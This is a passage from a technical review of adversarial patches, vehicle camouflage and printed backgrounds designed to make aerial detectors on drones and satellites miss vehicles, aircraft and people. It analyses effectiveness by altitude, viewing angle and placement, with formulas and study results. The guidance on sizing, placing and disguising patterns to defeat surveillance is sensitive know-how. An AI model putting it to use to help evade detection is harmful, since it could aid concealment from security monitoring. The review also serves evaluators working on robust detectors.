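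Pasted patches can also become less effective with height. *EVD4UAV* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2024) collected 6,284 nearly vertical drone images and pasted one pattern on every vehicle, 50 pixels wide in images from 50 m, 40 in those from 70 m and 30 in those from 90 m. These widths are close to those of a single printed sheet, which would shrink from 50 pixels at 50 m to 36 at 70 m and 28 at 90 m. White-box patches left Faster R-CNN with an average precision of 0.17 at 50 m, 0.29 at 70 m and 0.51 at 90 m. At the same heights, DETR, a transformer-based detector, scored 0.51, 0.74 and 0.87, and YOLOv8 scored 0.34, 0.10 and 0.75. Every detector scored 0.90 or above with a plain cover or a patch of random noise, so the DETR patch had little more effect at 90 m than a plain cover.

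Sun and colleagues then shrank the YOLOv8 patch, which allows a comparison at the same pixel width across all three heights. At 30 pixels wide, the patch left YOLOv8 with an average precision of 0.84 at 50 m, 0.40 at 70 m and 0.75 at 90 m. The patch probably worked better at 70 m than at 50 m because the vehicle appeared smaller and the patch covered more of it. But coverage can't explain why the patch worked less well at 90 m, where it covered an even larger share. Pixel count and share of the vehicle both matter, but neither alone predicts how well the patch works.

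The training images may be part of the difficulty. According to *CDUPatch* (2025), drone collections such as VisDrone show most vehicles from fixed altitudes and views, and patches trained on them tend to be shapeless patterns that generalise poorly to other sizes. To address this, *CDUPatch* crops vehicles at several resolutions and adds MSDrone, a set of more than 2,000 pairs of visible and infrared images from varied distances and viewpoints.

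### Why fine detail fades first

Shrestha and colleagues observe that Lu's method and the height-based one both treat scale as a property of the target. Their own band limit depends on the camera, so an attacker can get round it only by making the pattern's features physically larger, by printing the whole patch bigger or designing it in coarser blocks.

A short calculation shows why coarse blocks last longer. Take a square of a single colour that spans $n$ image pixels, with the camera's pixel grid falling on it at random. Pixels wholly inside the square record its true colour, and pixels on its edges record a mixture with the neighbouring colours. On average, the share of the square's area that keeps its true colour is

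$$\left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^2$$

for $n \ge 1$. That is 77% for a block 8 pixels wide, 56% at 4 pixels, 25% at 2 and zero at 1. With the virtual drone camera described earlier, a 45 cm block spans 8 pixels from 40 m and 4 from 80 m, so it still shows over half its true colour after the height doubles. A block 5.6 cm wide goes from 25% at 20 m to nothing at 40 m. It doesn't vanish, but every pixel that records it also records something else, and the contrasts that the optimiser relied on shrink.

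Software also resizes images, and programs differ in how they do it. *Area is all you need* (2023) describes an adversarial pattern that survived image compression but failed when the image was resized. The paper suggests that resizing may have smoothed away something essential, or that the video program FFmpeg may resize differently from the image library Pillow. An evaluator can remove that uncertainty by running tests through the target system's own resizing code.

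The total variation term gives a patch some protection against blurring. *ARMOR* (2026), which trains aerial detectors to resist patches, includes the term in its simulated attacks. But the term favours gradual shading, so the resulting pattern may not contain any large area of one colour.

### Building the pattern from clusters

Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, force the pattern into flat regions. They use SLIC, an established algorithm that groups an image's pixels into superpixels, meaning small patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. SLIC measures how far a pixel is from the centre of a cluster by

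$$D = \sqrt{\omega D_s^2 + D_c^2}$$

where $D_s$ is the distance between them in the image, $D_c$ is the difference in colour and $\omega$ sets how much position counts. Each pixel joins a nearby cluster and takes on that cluster's average colour. The result has flat areas with hard edges.

Earlier work ran SLIC once, before optimisation began, so the regions couldn't adapt. Bagley and colleagues run it at every step. The program clusters the current patch, applies the usual random transformations, pastes the patch onto photographs of people and runs YOLOv2. The loss is the highest objectness score plus 2.5 times the total variation. To update the patch, the gradient has to pass back through the clustering, which normally blocks it because each pixel belongs to one cluster or another with nothing in between. Bagley and colleagues hold the memberships fixed for the length of one step and derive

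$$\frac{\partial \hat{C}}{\partial C} = A\,\Gamma A^{\top}$$

for each colour channel. $C$ holds the pixel colours before clustering and $\hat{C}$ the colours after it. $A$ records which pixel belongs to which cluster, and $\Gamma$ divides by the number of pixels in each cluster. In effect, every pixel receives the average gradient of its cluster, so the optimiser moves whole regions of colour together. The next step clusters the patch afresh, and the boundaries can shift.

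In digital tests on YOLOv2, the two superpixel patches cut average precision from 100% to 22.2% and 16.3%, compared with 25.0% for the patch from Thys and colleagues and 92.2% for random noise. Clustering a patch after optimisation gave 30.6%, so the regions have to form during training. Some of the gap between the methods may exist because the two superpixel patches came from a sweep over 36 cluster counts and several other settings, while the older method was represented by a single patch. The superpixel patches usually transferred better to other detectors, although the older patch beat both on YOLOv5s.

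For the physical tests, Bagley and colleagues fixed a screen to life-sized cardboard figures and filmed them from 2 to 9 m away. The screen showed each patch in exactly the same place, but screens emit light and have no ink limits, so the trial is weak evidence of how printed patches would perform. The superpixel patches lowered YOLOv2's scores more than the older patch at most distances. All the optimised patches tended to weaken as the camera moved back, with some erratic jumps. Bagley and colleagues did not report the physical results for other detectors because those results were too poor. Nobody appears to have tried the method from the air.

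### What coarseness costs

A coarse pattern gives the optimiser fewer choices, which can weaken the patch at close range, where the camera could have recorded finer detail. *Area is all you need* includes a direct test, comparing an ordinary patch with one optimised for small sizes, as if seen from a distance. The ordinary patch became less effective when shrunk, while the size-optimised patch became less effective when enlarged. But the ordinary patch was more effective at every size, including the small ones, and the total area of the patch mattered more than its design in that experiment.

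*Using Frequency Attention to Make Adversarial Patch Powerful Against Person Detector* (2022) reports that a module controlling the pattern's fine and coarse components during optimisation made patches stronger, including after JPEG compression, which discards fine detail. However, leaving the module on until the end of optimisation suppressed too much of the pattern and weakened the patches.

Lian and colleagues compared coarse patches of 50 by 50 cells with finer ones of 150 by 150 in the aerial benchmark, and which was stronger depended on the detector. The finer patch was stronger against Faster R-CNN and SSD, leaving SSD with 13.5% of average precision compared with 25.1% under the coarser patch. The coarser patch was stronger against YOLOv2 and Swin Transformer, and the number of cells made little difference against most of the YOLOv5 models. Lian and colleagues chose 50 by 50 for the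 rest of their work because they expected simpler patterns to lose less between the screen and the camera.

Patches also seem to need a minimum level of detail. Bagley and colleagues found that patches with fewer than about 1,000 clusters had little effect on YOLOv2, and that more than 1,000 brought no further gain. Lu and colleagues tried five starting resolutions on DOTA and got the best result from 30 by 30, or 900 cells. Smaller grids did worse, and 40 by 40 and 50 by 50 did slightly worse, perhaps because the extra cells filled with noise. The two studies used different targets, detectors and methods, so the similarity between their figures may be a coincidence.

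If a minimum of around 1,000 regions holds for aerial detectors, patterns can't be made much coarser. By the pixel counts given earlier, a 2 m patch seen from 20 m has about five pixels for each region. From 40 m it has barely one, and almost every pixel mixes two or more colours. To get two pixels across each region at a satellite's resolution of 0.3 m per pixel, an attacker would need a patch about 19 m wide.

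## Allowing for the viewing angle

The pixel counts so far assume a camera directly above the patch. A roof patch can lose most of its pixels as a drone flies past, even if the drone stays at the same height.

### What tilt does to a flat patch

Suppose a camera at altitude $h$ points at a patch lying flat on a roof, with a nadir angle of $\theta$. The line of sight is the sloping side of a right-angled triangle of height $h$, so the distance to the patch is

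$$d = \frac{h}{\cos\theta}$$

A patch of width $s$ therefore spans $fs\cos\theta/h$ pixels from left to right, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. The side running away from the camera shrinks twice, once because of the distance and once because the camera sees it at a slant, which multiplies its apparent length by another $\cos\theta$. Multiplying the two sides gives the number of pixels in the patch:

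$$A_{\mathrm{px}} = \left(\frac{fs}{h}\right)^2 \cos^3\theta$$

The table applies this to the 2 m decal and virtual drone camera from the earlier example, with the camera 40 m up.

| Nadir angle | Distance to patch | Size in the image | Pixels in the whole patch | Share of the overhead count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0° | 40 m | 36 by 36 | 1,260 | 100% |
| 20° | 43 m | 33 by 31 | 1,050 | 83% |
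| 30° | 46 m | 31 by 27 | 820 | 65% |
| 45° | 57 m | 25 by 18 | 450 | 35% |
| 60° | 80 m | 18 by 9 | 160 | 13% |
| 70° | 117 m | 12 by 4 | 50 | 4% |

Viewing angles up to 20 degrees reduce the pixel count only slightly, but at 60 degrees the patch covers only as many pixels as it would from 113 m directly overhead. Two of the three cosine factors come from the increase in distance. If a drone instead circles at a constant distance, the count falls only as $\cos\theta$, and a patch at 60 degrees keeps half its pixels.

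Tilt also removes more detail from front to back than from left to right. At 60 degrees and 40 m, each pixel covers about 11 cm of the patch from left to right and 23 cm from front to back. To be resolved, a pair of light and dark stripes must be at least two pixels wide, which is 23 cm from left to right and 45 cm from front to back. Stripes that repeat every 30 cm could therefore show up clearly from one side of a car and blur to grey once the drone has flown a quarter of the way round it.

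The formula assumes that the camera turns to point at the patch, so it does not apply to a mapping camera that always points straight down. In an undistorted image from such a camera, a flat patch covers as many pixels at the edge of the frame as in the centre, because projection onto the flat sensor stretches objects near the edge just enough to cancel the shrinkage. An evaluator therefore needs to know how the camera is mounted as well as where the vehicle was.

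As the roof appears smaller, the sides of the vehicle come into view, so the model has more evidence of a vehicle while the patch fills fewer pixels. On a van-sized box 5 m long, 2 m wide and 2 m high, the 2 m patch covers 40% of the visible area from overhead, but 15% from 60 degrees off nadir, facing the long side.

### Measured success at different angles

Shrestha and colleagues tested their roof decal at different viewing angles in computer-rendered aerial scenes. The results below are again for the segmentation model SegFormer-B0. The second column applies the $\cos^3\theta$ formula to the middle angle of each band, and each number of misses is again the rate multiplied by the number of views.

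| Nadir angle | Share of overhead pixels | Views in which the model found the clean vehicle | Missed with the decal | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0° to 10° | 99% | 357 | 103 | 0.289 |
| 10° to 20° | 90% | 217 | 49 | 0.226 |
| 20° to 30° | 74% | 192 | 33 | 0.172 |
| 30° to 40° | 55% | 394 | 29 | 0.074 |
| 40° to 50° | 35% | 328 | 13 | 0.040 |
| 50° to 60° | 19% | 228 | 2 | 0.009 |
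| 60° to 70° | 8% | 80 | 0 | 0.000 |

The decal's success rate fell faster than its pixel count. Between 30 and 40 degrees, the decal kept more than half its pixels but only a quarter of its success rate. An unoptimised decal of the same size had almost no effect at any angle, so the decline was due to the optimised pattern becoming less effective. No misses in 80 views would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to 3.7% if the views were independent, but they again show only three vehicles.

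Geometry is only one possible cause. Shrestha and colleagues optimised the decal using only views within 8 degrees of nadir, so most of the table covers angles outside that range. Training over a wider range might make the decal stronger at a slant, though perhaps weaker directly overhead. To separate the effects of geometry and training, someone would need to optimise a second decal over the full range of angles and test both decals on the same views.

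The mix of vehicles and heights also changes from band to band, because each view had to show at least 250 pixels of the roof. At 65 degrees, a roof panel 2 m square meets this minimum only at heights below about 25 m, while the box truck's roof, at roughly 22 m², meets it from nearly 60 m. Low views should make the decal look more effective, but the box truck should make it look less effective, because the decal tended to improve that vehicle's outline. The published rates do not show which effect is larger.

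The success rate also fell steadily as the angle increased on three other segmentation models, DeepLabv3-R101, FCN-R50 and CLIPSeg (which finds whatever a text prompt describes). On SegFormer-B2 and one other model, it stayed below 12% and followed no clear pattern. The choice of model affected success more than a moderate tilt did. Within the range of angles used for optimisation, the success rate went from 1% on the most resistant model to 88% on DeepLabv3-R101, a wider gap than any one model showed over a 20-degree change.

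The four detectors showed no clear trend. Success stayed between 0% and 11% at every angle, and on FCOS and YOLOv8n it rose at angles beyond 55 degrees. On RetinaNet, the decal scored 3.2% at 15 degrees and 5.5% at 65 degrees, while the unoptimised control scored 2.6% and 5.4%. As with altitude, the decal had too little effect on these detectors to show whether angle weakens it. The team photographed the study's printed decals only from nearly overhead, so those tests don't show the effect of angle either.

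### A patch that always faces the camera

One response is to train the patch on drone images. Samridha Shrestha (not the Shrestha who led the decal study), Pathak and Viegas did this with the VisDrone collection in *Towards a Robust Adversarial Patch Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection* (2023). They argue that most earlier aerial work used satellite-type imagery, which lacks the range of perspectives, distances and brightness that a drone meets.

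Their simulation of perspective is limited, however. The program rotates the patch by up to 20 degrees either way within the plane of the image and scales it to 30% of the object's bounding box. This rotation leaves a square's area and right angles unchanged, whereas tilting the square 60 degrees away from the camera makes one side look half as long. The photographs show vehicles from many angles, but the pasted patch always faces the camera.

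In the digital tests, the optimised patch lowered the mean average precision of the detector YOLOv5 Small, averaged over cars, trucks, buses and people, from 0.66 to 0.11. A patch of random noise lowered it to 0.40. Averaged over all four detectors tested, the optimised patches reduced mean average precision by about 80% and the random ones by 37%. The patch made for YOLOv5 Small hid 78% of the cars that this detector had found in clean images, and it hid between 69% and 79% from the larger YOLOv5 models. These results exclude many of the most distant targets, because the team had first removed objects smaller than 0.05% of the image.

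Success on cars rose from 41% with a patch covering 20% of the bounding box to 78% with one covering 30%. At 60 degrees, the 2 m patch on the van covers only 15% of the visible vehicle and an even smaller share of its bounding box. A real roof patch could therefore drop below the smallest size in the experiment as the drone moved to one side. Samridha Shrestha and colleagues used photographs taken by a drone but did not photograph the patch from one. They leave physical tests to future work and give no breakdown by angle or distance.

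### Clothing for people seen from drones

People bend and turn, so a flat pattern on a person changes shape even when the camera stays still. *VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents printed clothing designed for this case. The program uses an image generator to produce a pattern, wraps it around a 3D model of a moving body, and renders the result against varied backgrounds. The training loss penalises any confident "person" box that overlaps the real person. Training covers views from every direction around the body and four image sizes, from 30% to 45% of the original height.

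The vertical range is much narrower, with the camera's elevation varying from 2 to 18 degrees. That corresponds to nadir angles of 72 to 88 degrees if the paper measures elevation from the horizontal, as is usual. A drone 50 m up would see a person at those angles only when it was about 160 m to 1.4 km away. Closer to overhead, it would mostly see the head and shoulders, a view the training range doesn't include.

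In digital tests, clothing optimised against Faster R-CNN hid the person from that detector in 93% of cases, from YOLOv8 in 66% and from YOLOv3 in 40%. Clothing optimised without training at several sizes hid the person from Faster R-CNN in 59% of cases. The best older method in the comparison reached 43%.

Yan and colleagues then printed the pattern on a long-sleeved T-shirt and trousers and used a real drone to film someone wearing them. They describe continuous changes in pose, angle and distance but don't report the altitude or angles, and they present the success rates only as a chart. They also count every frame in which the detector misses the person as a success, though it may have missed the same person in ordinary clothes in some of those frames. The trial is evidence that the pattern can still work when printed on clothes and filmed from a drone, but an evaluator can't use it to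 set a range of altitudes or angles.

### Covering the whole vehicle

Most research on wide viewing angles has moved from flat patches to patterns that cover an entire object. *AngleRoCL* (2025), a study of ground-level stop signs, reports that existing patches work only over fixed or narrow ranges of angle, and that earlier attempts to widen the range mostly concerned the surfaces of 3D objects. *FCA* (2022) covered a vehicle's full body with a pattern because a patch on one flat part failed from several viewpoints, at long distance or when something partly hid the car.

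A pattern covering the van-sized box fills about 3,200 pixels from 40 m overhead and 1,100 at 60 degrees, compared with 1,260 and 160 for the roof patch. But the pattern must work on surfaces that face in different directions, and software can't simply paste it into a photograph. The usual solution is a differentiable renderer, which draws a 3D model from a chosen viewpoint and calculates how each point on the model's surface affects the detector's score.

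The result can depend heavily on the renderer. According to *ACTIVE* (2023), a detector missed the car with the *FCA* design in *FCA*'s original images but detected it normally when the same design was rendered in Unreal Engine 4, a game engine with more realistic graphics.

Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, tried to reduce this dependence by reconstructing the vehicle from photographs with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many soft, coloured ellipsoids that a program can quickly draw from any direction. Lou and colleagues separate the surface's own colour from the light falling on it, because otherwise the optimiser can create a pattern that changes with the viewpoint, which nobody could print.

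They also changed how training chooses its views. Expectation over transformation lowers the average loss, so a pattern can do well on average and still fail badly from a few directions. In R-PGA, the program selects a combination of angle, distance and light with probability

$$P_i = \frac{e^{L_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{L_j/\tau}}$$

where $L_i$ is the loss for that combination and $\tau$, set to 1, controls how strongly the program favours difficult cases. With only two views to choose from, one with a loss of 0.9 and the other with a loss of 0.1, it would pick the harder view 69% of the time. Lou and colleagues prove that this sampling follows, on average, the gradient of

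$$J = \tau \log \sum_i e^{L_i/\tau}$$

which is a smooth approximation to the largest single loss. In effect, the optimiser concentrates on the views from which the detector still finds the car.

The simulated test covered nadir angles from 0 to 90 degrees, distances of 5, 10, 15 and 20 m, six kinds of weather and every side of the car, in 4,320 images. Across six detectors, average precision fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Without the selective sampling it fell to 0.10, so most of the effect came from other parts of the method. The pattern had much less effect on two larger vision models, lowering DINO's average precision from 0.90 to 0.74 and GLIP's from 0.94 to 0.67.

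For the physical test, Lou and colleagues put printed stickers on a 1:24 model car and photographed it from 20 to 50 cm away, equivalent to about 5 to 12 m for a full-sized car. The camera was 30 or 60 degrees above the horizontal. YOLOv3's average precision fell from 0.91 to 0.28, but the same pattern had reduced it further in simulation, to 0.02. They did not use an aircraft, and the paper is mainly about self-driving cars. The greatest distance they simulated equals the lowest height at which Shrestha and colleagues tested their decal.

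Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended the simulated distance to 40 m in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*. They optimised a pattern against four detectors together and placed the camera 0 to 50 degrees above the horizontal, so every view was at least 40 degrees from nadir. The camera was at most about 31 m above the car. They counted an attack as successful when the detector's confidence fell below 50%. This happened in 77% of cases on the four detectors used for optimisation, 82% on other convolutional detectors and 80% on other transformer-based ones.

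The experiments also show two difficulties in training one pattern for every side. Each view shows only part of the vehicle, but the loss term that smooths the pattern acts on the whole pattern, so training gradually erases useful detail on the hidden side. Liu and colleagues prevent changes to the parts hidden in the current view. Without this safeguard, success on the other convolutional detectors fell by about 9 points. The optimiser also tends to concentrate the effect on compact areas such as the front and rear. Hiding random blocks of the pattern during training spreads the effect out, and raised success by about 6 points.

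Even so, the pattern worked best towards the front, rear and roof and worst from the side at ground level. Success was higher near the top of the elevation range, which is weak evidence that the pattern would work against a drone, but the test stopped well short of overhead. On a 1:18 model vehicle with a printed covering, the success rate was 66% on the detectors used for optimisation and 71% to 73% on the others. As with R-PGA, the camera was not airborne.

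An earlier paper from the same team, *Fully Covered Adversarial Camouflage Against Remote Sensing Detection* (2025), focuses on drones. Its training varies the distance, simulates atmospheric scattering, and encourages consistent results from frame to frame. The paper reports digital and physical tests and a temporal attack success rate of 84.5%.

### What an attacker gives up for more coverage

A pattern that covers the windows makes a vehicle hard to drive, and a detailed full-body wrap needs a large vinyl printer and trained installers. *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues, 2024) measures how much such practical limits reduce attack success, using synthetic vehicles in overhead scenes at 12.5 cm per pixel. The first set of results comes from the renderer used for optimisation, and the second from Blender,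 a more realistic renderer that was not used for optimisation.

| Pattern on the vehicle | Success, optimisation renderer | Success, Blender |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unrestricted, over the whole body | 95.8% | 70.0% |
| Blocks about 15 cm wide | 94.8% | 63.8% |
| Unrestricted, with windows left clear | 75.8% | 44.4% |
| Blocks, clear windows, limited colours chosen by the optimiser | 68.4% | 42.2% |
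| Blocks, clear windows, five colours from the background | 12.7% | 44.6% |
| Random blocks in five background colours | 3.2% | 20.2% |

The success rate here is the number of vehicles that the detectors newly missed, minus the number they newly found, divided by the number they found originally. Using coarse blocks barely lowered this rate in the first renderer, probably because a camera at this resolution could not have recorded much finer detail. Leaving the windows clear lowered it by 20 points there and by about 26 in Blender.

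Restricting the pattern to background colours nearly eliminated success in the optimisation renderer but made little difference in Blender. Random blocks also did much better in Blender, so some of the 44.6% probably comes from ordinary camouflage. The remaining 24 points are a better estimate of what optimisation added, but an imperfect one because the random blocks also covered the windows.

All these figures come from detectors trained on synthetic images. On real aerial photographs, those detectors reached an average precision of 50% to 63%, while versions trained on real images exceeded 80%. The team printed nothing, so the table is more useful for comparing restrictions than for predicting how a painted vehicle would fare.

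An effective pattern may also be obvious to a person. Yeghiazaryan and colleagues found that an optimiser with no limits on colour tends to produce saturated colours, which would stand out to anyone watching the video. Yan and colleagues added a loss term that shifts the colours of their clothing towards military ones such as jungle green and desert yellow. This raised a measure of colour similarity to the surroundings from 64% to 75%, but they don't report how much it reduced the attack's success.

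Yeghiazaryan and colleagues also scored designs for production cost, ease of installation and ease of driving. The unrestricted wrap received the lowest possible score, −3. Five-colour blocks, which someone could make from stickers, and the small roof patch that Du and colleagues printed both received the highest, +3. But the roof patch would span only about 10 by 7 pixels in these images, which Yeghiazaryan and colleagues judged too small to be effective.

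## Choosing where the pattern goes: on the object, beside it or in the background

An attacker can put the pattern on the target, on the ground beside it, or on a sheet large enough for the whole target to stand on.

A patch on the object covers features that the detector uses, such as the edge of a windscreen or the join between a wing and the fuselage, and adds colours and edges computed to lower the detector's score. A plain sheet of the same size only covers features.

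A patch beside an object can lower the object's detection score without covering any of it. A neural network calculates each box's score from an area of the image called the receptive field, which is usually much larger than the object. A strip of patterned paper a metre from a car is normally inside that area. Because the car is still in full view, the pattern has to outweigh the evidence from the car.

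Detectors also learn from the places where objects usually appear. Woo and Lee report that a patch around a vehicle disturbs cues such as road texture, the structure of car parks, shadows and local contrast. A sheet beneath the target replaces most of these cues, including the contrast along the target's whole outline.

### On an aircraft or next to it

Adhikari and colleagues compared patches placed on aircraft with patches placed beside the aircraft. They attacked a YOLOv2 detector trained on DOTA, using 2,200 image tiles with aircraft to optimise each patch and another 850 to test it. The loss combined the highest objectness score with the two printability terms described earlier. They sized each patch as a fraction of the width and height of the aircraft's bounding box and added it to the images digitally.

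The aircraft that the detector found in the clean images served as the correct answers, so average precision started at 100%. A patch of random noise, with the same size and position, served as a control for the effect of covering part of the image.

| Patch | Share of the box's area | Average precision with noise | With the optimised pattern | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
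| On the aircraft, 0.2 of the box's width and height | 4% | 52.3% | 5.6% | 46.7 |
| On the aircraft, 0.1 of the box's width and height | 1% | 94.0% | 37.8% | 56.2 |
| Beside the aircraft, 0.2 of the box's width and height | 4% | 99.0% | 83.3% | 15.7 |

The larger patch on the aircraft was the most effective. At a threshold where 80% of detections were correct, the detector found none of the aircraft that carried it. But noise alone removed nearly half the average precision, probably because an aircraft fills only part of its bounding box, so a square in the middle can hide much of the fuselage. The smaller patch is better evidence that the pattern itself matters. The patch beside the aircraft had less than a third of the smaller patch's effect, despite having four times its area.

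Adhikari and colleagues also tried two patches on each aircraft, each 0.075 of the box's width and height, because small pieces may fit an irregular surface better. Together they covered about the same area as the single small patch and worked no better.

Another version had to be less conspicuous. Its loss included a measure of colourfulness,

$$K = \sqrt{d_u^2 + d_v^2} + \tfrac{3}{10}\sqrt{m_u^2 + m_v^2}$$

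where each pixel has a red-green difference $u = R - G$ and a yellow-blue difference $v = (R+G)/2 - B$. Over the whole patch, $m$ is the average of each difference and $d$ is its standard deviation. A grey pattern scores zero, however strong its contrasts. The less colourful patch was much weaker than the ordinary small one, so colour seems to have done much of the work against this detector.

None of this study's experiments varies the camera's distance or the gap between the aircraft and the patch beside it, although Shrestha and colleagues cite it for the effect of distance. In the closest test, the team shrank the large pattern to the size of the small one. The shrunken pattern lowered average precision by 23.6 points more than noise did, while the pattern designed at that size lowered it by 56.2 points more than noise. Shrinking the pattern changes its size relative to the aircraft,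 whereas raising the camera makes both appear smaller in proportion.

Adhikari and colleagues did not print any of the patches, but they expected printed ones to have a similar effect because the training included changes in size, rotation, noise and contrast.

### Strips around a car

In digital tests on cars, patches beside the target worked much better than patches on it. Woo and Lee attacked a YOLOv3 detector in street scenes photographed from about 40 m up. They compared a rectangle on the roof with three strips around the car and with two strips, one along each side, using random patterns in the same places as controls. Without a patch, the detector's mean average precision was 56.2%.

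| Placement | Area when printed | Mean drop in objectness, random pattern | Mean drop in objectness, optimised pattern | Mean average precision, random pattern | Mean average precision, optimised pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roof | 1.0 m² | 29.1% | 72.6% | 20.0% | 6.0% |
| Three strips around the car | 1.9 m² | 20.7% | 85.5% | 27.3% | 7.5% |
| Two strips at the sides | 1.3 m² | 15.7% | 67.4% | 39.7% | 10.9% |

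The three strips lowered objectness the most, although the roof patch reduced average precision slightly more. Random strips halved average precision without covering the car, possibly because the detector drew false boxes on them. Evaluators therefore need an unoptimised control for patches on the ground as well as for patches on the target.

The strips may have worked better than the square beside the aircraft because they covered more of the surroundings. Removing one strip made the drop in objectness 18 points smaller. But the two studies also used different targets, detectors and measures, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of coverage. Before printing, the strips reduced objectness more than the roof patch did, but once both were printed, the roof patch reduced it more.

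### A printed background under the target

Some researchers have moved the whole pattern off the target. *Universal Physical Adversarial Attack via Background Image* (2022) proposes printing the pattern on a single background and placing objects on it, arguing that attaching a patch to each object is difficult in practice and doesn't suit complex shapes.

Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CBA*, developed this idea for aircraft under the name Contextual Background Attack. They photograph a model aircraft against black, and software extracts its outline as a mask $M$, which is 1 on the aircraft and 0 elsewhere. The patch is then

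$$P = p_0 \odot M + p^* \odot (1 - M)$$

where $p_0$ is the photograph and $p^*$ is the pattern. Only the pixels around the aircraft can change, so the optimiser has to hide an aircraft that remains in full view.

To train such a pattern, Lian and colleagues paste the whole patch, including its own aircraft, next to each real aircraft in the training images, so the detector processes both. They do not fit the pattern around the real aircraft because they found that one outline did not match other types of aircraft or other views closely enough, and the patch hid parts of them. The loss is the mean objectness of all the detector's detections, as in the AP-PA attack described earlier, plus 1.5 times the total variation. In tests against the SSD detector, giving total variation too little or too much weight made the printed patch less effective.

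In the physical trial, Lian and colleagues tested 20 detectors on 18 model aircraft at a scale of 1:400. They compared the printed backgrounds with patches from their earlier aerial benchmark, placed on or beside the aircraft. The table gives the average confidence for nine of the detectors, each attacked with patches made for it. Confidences below 0.2 count as zero.

| Detector | No patch | Patch on the aircraft | Patch beside it | Printed background |
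| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SSD | 0.996 | 0.246 | 0.929 | 0.000 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.996 | 0.503 | 0.968 | 0.264 |
| Swin Transformer | 0.998 | 0.867 | 0.889 | 0.022 |
| YOLOv2 | 0.862 | 0.038 | 0.771 | 0.000 |
| YOLOv3 | 0.897 | 0.851 | 0.774 | 0.014 |
| YOLOv5n | 0.816 | 0.704 | 0.764 | 0.000 |
| Mask R-CNN | 0.933 | 0.839 | 0.743 | 0.126 |
| TOOD | 0.819 | 0.179 | 0.704 | 0.000 |
| VarifocalNet | 0.921 | 0.701 | 0.847 | 0.438 |

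At least ten of the 20 detectors found none of the aircraft on the printed backgrounds, while patches beside the aircraft had little effect on most detectors. Some of the backgrounds also worked well against detectors they weren't made for. The one made for YOLOv5n hid all 18 aircraft from seven other detectors, including RetinaNet and Cascade R-CNN, though YOLOv5m still had an average confidence of 0.39. The background made for YOLOv2 transferred poorly and lowered YOLOv5m's confidence only from 0.90 to 0.89.

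The placements differed in area. A background could be as large as the aircraft's whole bounding box, while a patch on the aircraft has to leave most of it visible to be worth using. To check whether size and position explained the result, Lian and colleagues put the older patterns in the same arrangement as their own, and the detectors still recognised the aircraft. This is good evidence that the new pattern matters, but they show the check only in pictures, without a success rate, and did not report a test with a plain sheet.

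They also photographed the models under different lighting and from different angles, and no aircraft was correctly recognised with a confidence above 0.2. The paper gives neither the angles in degrees nor the camera's distance, so its results can't be converted into a range of drone heights.

The digital tests did not predict the physical results. In the digital tests, software pasted the contextual patches beside the aircraft rather than beneath them, and YOLOv2 kept 63% of its average precision, compared with 6% when the older patches were on the aircraft. The ranking of patches from the earlier benchmark also differed between digital and physical tests. YOLOv5n kept 39% of its average precision in software with a patch beside each aircraft and 84% with one on it, but in the model trial the patch beside the aircraft barely lowered YOLOv5n's confidence.

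Later background attacks address specific weaknesses. *Dual Ensemble Enhanced Physical Attacks on Aerial Detection* (2025) divides the patch into two segments and optimises them with two detectors to improve transfer. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Fooling Aerial Detectors by Background Attack via Dual-Adversarial-Induced Error Identification*, aim to produce false detections as well as missed targets. Yan, Wang and colleagues, in *Background Attack Based on Visual Concealment for Remote Sensing Object Detection*, try to balance the attack's strength against how easily people can see the pattern.

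### Trading strength against area

A more effective background patch often needs more material. *Physical Adversarial Background Patch Against Aerial Object Detection Based on Pareto Efficiency* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem. According to Woo and Lee, the method uses Pareto-efficient optimisation to balance the patch's effectiveness against its area.

A design is Pareto-efficient if no alternative improves on it in one respect without being worse in another. If $A$ is a patch's area and $S$ is its attack strength, patch 1 dominates patch 2 when

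$$A_1 \le A_2 \quad \text{and} \quad S_1 \ge S_2$$

and at least one of the two inequalities is strict. An attacker can discard every dominated patch. The remaining patches form the Pareto front, along which any gain in strength costs more area.

In Adhikari and colleagues' aircraft tests, the small patch on the aircraft covered 1% of the bounding box and lowered average precision by 62 points in total, while the large one covered 4% and lowered it by 94 points. The choice between them depends on how much area the attacker can use. The patch beside the aircraft was worse than either, because it also covered 4% but lowered average precision by only 17 points. If the attacker can't touch the aircraft, though, both patches on it are ruled out, and the useful comparison is between backgrounds of different sizes.

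The success rate for a very large sheet is little guide to how well a smaller one would work. By testing sheets of several sizes, an evaluator could find the size at which the pattern starts to have an effect and check whether a sheet that large would fit at the site.

### Many targets in one image

A patch that hides one aircraft may not hide another across the airfield. *Threatening Patch Attacks on Object Detection in Optical Remote Sensing Images* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) describes objects in these images as globally sparse and locally dense, meaning they form tight groups separated by large empty areas. The paper's attack therefore changes small regions inside every object's bounding box.

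The program divides each box into a grid, with more cells for larger objects. It masks one cell at a time and measures how much the detector's output changes, then attacks about half the cells, choosing those with the largest changes. One part of the loss lowers the class scores. The other moves the detected boxes away from their original positions:

$$L_{\mathrm{box}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max \mathrm{IoU}(B_i, \hat{B}_i)$$

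Here $B_i$ is the original box for object $i$, $\hat{B}_i$ denotes the boxes detected after the attack, and IoU is intersection over union. An object adds nothing to this term once no detected box overlaps its original box. An older loss was designed to stretch every box over the whole image, which small, scattered changes could not achieve. Its large gradients could also overwhelm those from the class scores.

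On 2,000 images from DIOR, a collection of overhead images with 20 types of object, the attack lowered the mean average precision of Faster R-CNN from 88.3% to 47.8% and that of YOLOv4 from 89.5% to 20.3%. It changed about 6% of the pixels. Choosing the cells at random still lowered Faster R-CNN's score to 52.8%, so most of the effect did not depend on finding the best part of each object.

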